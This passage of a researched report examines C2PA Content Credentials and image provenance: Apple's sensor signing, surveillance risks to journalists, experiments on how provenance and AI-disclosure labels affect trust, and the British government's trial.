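Gregory, who works for the human rights group WITNESS, considers this the most reliable way yet of capturing a photograph that people can trust. He helped assess C2PA's risks, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Other specialists are less convinced, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that developers had asked what the feature proves if someone photographs a screen. Apple checks the sensor data for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple doesn't specify in its technical paper whether it checks for screens.

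Reference Image is also far from universal. Users have to turn it on, Apple didn't offer it in China at launch, and iPhone users in the European Union could view reference images but not take them. PhotoWorkout examined a test version, which did not appear to use Content Credentials. A newspaper that receives pictures from both iPhones and C2PA cameras may therefore have to check two kinds of record. Apple also plans to support SynthID, which would help users identify some AI-edited pictures but wouldn't make the two signing systems compatible.

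### Could credentials expose the people who use them?

WITNESS supports provenance records but worries that governments could use them for surveillance. In July 2026, it published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which includes seven scenarios showing how this might happen. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes several of these scenarios.

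In one imagined case, a documentary filmmaker enters her name and email address when she installs her editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file still contains her name.

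Leaving out names wouldn't remove every risk. A government could collect a photographer's published work and use the times, places and device details to reconstruct her movements over several months. It could also require journalists to register their identity before they could sign anything, and C2PA's specification would not prevent this. When someone checks a picture, some validators contact an outside server, which may log the viewer's internet address and the picture.

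Most of these cases are hypothetical, so they don't show how often credentials have exposed anyone. But C2PA's own harms assessment, *Initial Adoption Assessment*, considers the possibility that authorities will use provenance data to strengthen surveillance and infer criminal intent, and rates the risk "high" on four of five measures. WITNESS is a C2PA member, and its work informed the coalition's assessment of harms.

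C2PA responds that people should control what they reveal. Using the standard is optional, and the specification strongly encourages software companies to let creators choose which information to include. It also allows people to redact assertions, leaving a note in the record that something was removed. These protections would help the filmmaker only if her software made the choice clear. The standard can also become mandatory in practice, as it did for her when her international distributors required C2PA software.

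Technical methods can also hide a signer's identity. If a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, anyone can tell that the pictures came from the same camera, even without a name. Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new certificate for each picture. According to Paquin, this stops viewers from linking the pictures, but the organisation that issued the certificates can still trace each one. Apple puts the same signature on every reference picture, but developers quoted by InfoQ pointed out that users still depend on Apple's cloud for their anonymity.

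Paquin has built prototypes that would hide a signer's identity even from the certificate's issuer. One uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A photographer could prove that she had a valid certificate from a trusted issuer without showing which certificate it was. Current validators can't read these proofs, so the public would lose the easy check that makes credentials useful to them.

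She could also make her own certificate under a pseudonym, but its issuer wouldn't be on the trust list. Small outlets could be left off the list too. Fortune (2025) describes a report in which the World Privacy Forum warns that independent journalists may struggle to get trusted status because the criteria are not fully public. If platforms start to favour pictures from recognised signers, they could promote a misleading photograph from a ministry with a trusted certificate over a genuine one from a local reporter without one.

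## Do provenance labels protect the credibility of honest users?

In the largest experiment on provenance labels, people trusted genuine news photographs, and the outlets that published them, slightly more when the pictures had a label. This could help a newspaper whose readers suspect a real picture is AI-generated. There is far less evidence that a label helps an honest publisher of synthetic media. In the small study that comes closest to testing this, viewers were often comfortable with how someone had disclosed the use of AI but still didn't trust the picture. If credentials become common, people may distrust honest publishers who can't provide them.

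### Six outlets and four versions of a label

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, tested labels on 6,114 adults. Each person rated two outlets from their own country, one the public trusts more and one it trusts less. The pairs were NRK and ABC Nyheter in Norway, BBC News and The Sun in Britain, and CBS News and HuffPost in the United States. For each outlet, people saw three article previews, mostly about finance and economics, and the researchers randomly chose which version of the label appeared under the pictures.

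The shortest label was only a Content Credentials logo. The middle one added the picture's source, date and location, and a note about edits. The fullest also detailed the edits, described the picture and explained how the newsroom had verified it. The table shows how much each label raised people's ratings on seven-point scales, compared with no label.

| | Clarity about the picture's origin | Credibility of the outlet's pictures | Trust in the outlet |
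|---|---|---|---|
| **Logo only** | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| **Source details** | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| **Full details** | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

Even the fullest label made only a modest difference to average trust in the outlets, which was 3.91 without a label. People's existing opinions of the outlets mattered much more. In the United States, the logo alone did not raise trust, which is a problem because newsrooms have tended to choose small labels to avoid cluttering the page.

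Labels may have less effect in ordinary use than they did in the experiment. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that they displayed the labels prominently. Participants were also asked, before rating their trust in an outlet, how clear it was who had made each picture, when, and whether anyone had edited it. People who saw no label would have realised that they knew none of this, which could have lowered their trust and made the labels look more effective.

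The researchers often couldn't find out how a picture had been edited, so they used the same placeholder text throughout the labels and made up some other missing details. The experiment therefore shows that readers respond to detail, whether or not it is accurate. A dishonest outlet might gain just as much trust by inventing a picture's history.

The researchers collected the data in October and November 2024, and people have seen many more convincing AI pictures since then. They might now value a label more, or be less willing to believe it. Most importantly, the researchers deliberately left out generated images, so their results show a gain for genuine photographs but don't show one for publishers who use generative AI honestly.

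### What the BBC found

The BBC has tried Content Credentials on selected stories from BBC Verify, its fact-checking team. *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) reported that 83 per cent of 1,200 respondents said they trusted the media more after seeing the credentials. But the respondents had chosen to take part, answered only three multiple-choice questions and judged for themselves how their trust had changed. The BBC's separate quantitative research, which is probably a better guide, found that the effect on trust was "primarily neutral", with some signs of an increase.

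It is also unclear which readers' trust increases most. Monday and Strappelli found that provenance information raised trust in BBC News content among people who did not use the BBC. In the six-outlet experiment, labels improved the credibility of pictures slightly more among people who already used the outlet.

Many of the pictures the BBC receives come from devices that don't support C2PA, so its labels combined its own signature with journalists' explanations of how they had verified the picture, according to BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*. The fullest label in the six-outlet experiment included similar information. Readers may therefore have been responding to the journalists' checks rather than the signed record. A newspaper could describe those checks in an ordinary caption, though a signature would help people confirm who wrote the description after someone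 shared the picture elsewhere.

### Should a less trusted outlet gain more?

In the six-outlet experiment, labels helped the less trusted outlets slightly more. The extra gain was about 0.05 points for each step up in detail, or 0.16 points between no label and the fullest one. This would close only a small part of the roughly one-point gap between more and less trusted outlets.

The result may encourage struggling outlets, but it isn't necessarily good for readers. In the survey the researchers used to choose outlets, 15 per cent of people in Britain trusted The Sun and 63 per cent distrusted it. If The Sun publishes a genuine agency photograph with an accurate record, its readers have good reason to trust the photograph more. But participants rated how much they trusted the outlet's information in general, and the history of a few pictures is weak evidence that the rest is reliable.

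Some outlets with low public trust may be more reliable than people think, and for those outlets the gain would bring readers' trust closer to what the outlets deserve. The experiment can't show this, because it did not measure the outlets' accuracy or include misleading articles. A better test would put accurate labels on pictures in both true and misleading articles, to see whether readers became better at telling the articles apart.

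A smaller experiment suggests that labelling a picture can raise trust in the article around it. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues had 202 people choose articles from invented outlets. Some saw a C2PA label under the pictures, and others saw a label that graded the information about the picture from A to E. Every type of label raised trust in the article, but none significantly raised trust in the picture. When asked what the label meant, 44 per cent of those who had seen one chose "how trustworthy the article is", although it described only the picture.

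Depending on the label, only 2 to 6 per cent of these readers clicked to find out what it meant. This matters for designs that show a logo first and the details only when someone opens them. If 4 per cent of readers opened the full details, the figures from the six-outlet experiment would imply an average trust gain of about 0.14 points instead of 0.50.

### Records that reveal an edit

Provenance records are also supposed to make people trust altered pictures less. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nine images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with it. Two were deceptive composites of material from different sources. When participants could see how the composites were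 made, their trust in them fell by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and their belief in the claims about them fell by nearly 0.9.

The effect on honest items depended on the condition of the record. About half the participants saw only normal records, and their trust in honest items hardly changed. The others saw some records marked "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the file with software that didn't update the record, or "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the record. Trust in honest items fell by 0.53 points when the record was incomplete and by 1.14 when it was invalid.

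Participants seem to have mistaken a problem with the provenance record for a problem with the picture. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". Caution about a picture with an invalid record is reasonable, but a newspaper could produce an incomplete record by resizing a photograph in old software. An honest publisher that adopts credentials before all its tools support them might therefore lose trust.

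Provenance also did little to expose false claims about unaltered pictures. For unaltered lifestyle pictures, belief in the claims rose by 0.21 points, but people's answers were no closer to the truth on average. This would happen if people became equally more willing to believe true and false claims.

These results are less certain than those of the six-outlet experiment. Everyone rated the feed without provenance first, so some opinions may have changed because people looked at the same items twice. The findings about incomplete and invalid records also come from only a few items.

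Both composites were deceptive, so people were right to trust them less. Feng and colleagues worried that viewers might also distrust harmless composites, such as a photograph with a logo added, but did not test any. An honest publisher of synthetic media has the same problem, because an accurate provenance record draws attention to the alteration even when nobody meant to mislead.

### Honest records on AI-generated pictures

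A plain AI label can make people doubt a true claim. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 1,354 people judged social media posts that paired true or false claims with real or AI-generated pictures. With labels, people were less likely to believe true claims paired with AI-generated pictures, and they were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. But the labels read only "AI-Generated", so a fuller provenance record might have worked better.

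LeeYouk tested fuller provenance records in an experimental social media feed, where creators could mark the parts of a picture that AI had changed and explain why. Fifteen viewers judged nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Three of the posts had fully AI-generated pictures, three had partly AI-edited pictures and three had original ones.

Viewers who were comfortable with a disclosure did not always trust the picture. A generated picture of a world leader scored 3.53 out of 5 for comfort with its disclosure but 1.73 for trust in its authenticity. In 26 of the 135 ratings, the viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but distrusted the picture. One viewer explained, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less."

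A generated picture is not evidence that an event happened, so viewers should trust it less as a record once they know how it was made, and that drop in trust isn't a failure of disclosure. An honest publisher needs viewers to keep trusting the publisher itself and any parts of the picture that AI did not change. Eleven of the 15 viewers said that seeing a creator's history of disclosures helped them judge the creator's reputation, which suggests that a good history of disclosure might protect trust in the creator.

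An AI-enhanced photograph of graves scored much higher for trust, at 3.47, so marking the altered parts may help people keep some trust in the rest. But one viewer trusted the photograph less because the editing seemed "inauthentic and unnecessary". The pictures also differed in what they showed, and nobody saw the same picture without the fuller record, so we can't tell from the study whether the extra information raised or lowered trust.

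The study also found that creators' own records can be unreliable. Fifteen other creators each posted three pictures. On the fully generated picture, six marked nearly all of it as AI-generated, three marked only part of it and six marked nothing. One creator described their AI use as "audio cleanup" in all three posts, although none had any sound. Software that recorded AI edits automatically could prevent many of these mistakes, but creators would still have to explain why they made the edits.

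### Does it help to describe the human role?

Most of the evidence on labels that describe people's part in the work comes from text, and it is mixed. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study by Merle, Krueger and Schneider in which people considered messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". A publisher that used AI for only part of the work therefore has good reason to say so. But this comparison doesn't show that "AI-assisted" work is as credible as work with no AI label.

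*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from another experiment, with 997 people. Readers did not find articles credited to AI, or to AI and a person together, significantly less credible than articles credited to a person, so there was no clear penalty that describing the human role could offset. Credibility fell when readers learned later that someone had concealed the use of AI.

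Other experiments found that disclosing AI use reduced trust, and describing the human role did not reliably prevent this. In the Trusting News research, fuller explanations restored some of the lost trust, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when people said a human had reviewed the work. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, participants were willing to subscribe in 33 per cent of sessions where lightly edited articles carried a detailed note, compared with 50 per cent of sessions without a disclosure. The note mentioned human review but also listed the AI's tasks, so the mention of review may have reassured readers while the list put them off. The study had few participants, so the difference could also be due to chance.

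Context also helps with pictures, but the privacy explanation tested in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) only reduced the loss of trust in a news organisation.

A more detailed credential could therefore reduce the disclosure penalty, but there is no good evidence that it would eliminate it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same AI-edited picture with a plain AI label, with a description of the human role, or with that description in a signed record. Comparing the last two would show whether the signature adds any trust.

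### The British government's trial

On 6 October 2026, the British government announced that it was testing C2PA's Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. The public, journalists and fact-checkers can use free tools to check who created a file, whether it came from an official channel, and whether someone edited it or used AI. The government said this would help people confirm that content was official and had not been "misleadingly altered". It overstated the second benefit, because a credential can list edits but can't show whether they are misleading.

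The government did not explain in its announcement how it would judge the trial. It would first need to measure how many credentials remain attached after officials post the files on social media, and how many people open the credentials. If hardly anyone sees them, the government can't tell from the trial whether they work.

The government would also need a randomised experiment, which could show people genuine government posts, altered copies and complete fakes, but let only half the participants see the credentials. The trial should count as a success if the credentials make people believe more of the genuine posts and fewer of the others. A general rise in trust in the government would be a worse measure, because people might also become more willing to believe a misleading post with a valid signature.

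The experiment should include an openly disclosed AI picture, since the evidence is weakest for honest uses of AI. It should also include genuine posts without credentials, for example from a local council, to check that people don't start to doubt them. Fact-checkers are more likely than the public to inspect a file, so the government could separately measure whether credentials help them check posts faster or with fewer mistakes.

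### When a missing credential starts to count

A missing credential is weak evidence that a picture is fake while most honest publishers don't use credentials. Suppose 1,000 news pictures are circulating online, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and none of the fakes has a valid credential. The table shows what a viewer could infer from a missing credential as more of the genuine pictures have one.

| Genuine pictures with a credential | Genuine pictures without one | Fakes without one | Chance that a picture without one is genuine |
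|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| **50%** | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| **90%** | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| **99%** | 9 | 100 | 8% |

When 10 per cent of genuine pictures have credentials, their absence is almost no reason for suspicion. At 90 per cent, a picture without credentials is slightly more likely to be fake than genuine. Viewers would be sensible to doubt it, but they would also doubt the 90 genuine pictures that lack credentials. At 99 per cent, the few honest publishers still without credentials would find it very hard to be believed.

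The example assumes that fakes never have valid credentials, which is optimistic given the security flaws that Golaszewski and colleagues found. It also assumes that every credential reaches the viewer, but LeeYouk cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61 per cent of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. If credentials on genuine photographs reached viewers at the same rate, 90 per cent adoption would still leave about 406 genuine pictures without a visible credential. A picture without one would then have an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, so viewers could infer very little from a missing credential.

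The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says that the success of Content Credentials in increasing trust will depend on secure and widespread use. A valid credential can support a genuine picture even when few other pictures have one, but only for viewers who notice the credential and understand it.

Some honest people will have good reasons not to use credentials even when most publishers do. A person who films police violence might need to hide their location and personal details, which products using the C2PA standard can record, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. Others will have older phones or cameras that don't support credentials. If Nekima Levy Armstrong's husband had filmed her arrest on such a phone, viewers who relied on credentials might have doubted his genuine video but accepted an altered picture signed by the White House.

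Nobody knows how strongly people would react to missing credentials once they were used to seeing them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarises research in which warnings on some items made the others seem more credible, so marks of authenticity might make unmarked pictures seem less credible. Forstner and colleagues labelled two of the four articles they offered people each time, and the labels did not significantly affect which articles people chose. But the study was small, and most people are still unfamiliar with these labels.

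Newsrooms could protect some of the people who can't use credentials by following the BBC's approach. Journalists would check an unsigned picture and then sign a record of what they had confirmed, without revealing who took it. But readers would have to trust the newsroom, and the approach wouldn't help a witness whose video no newsroom had time to check.
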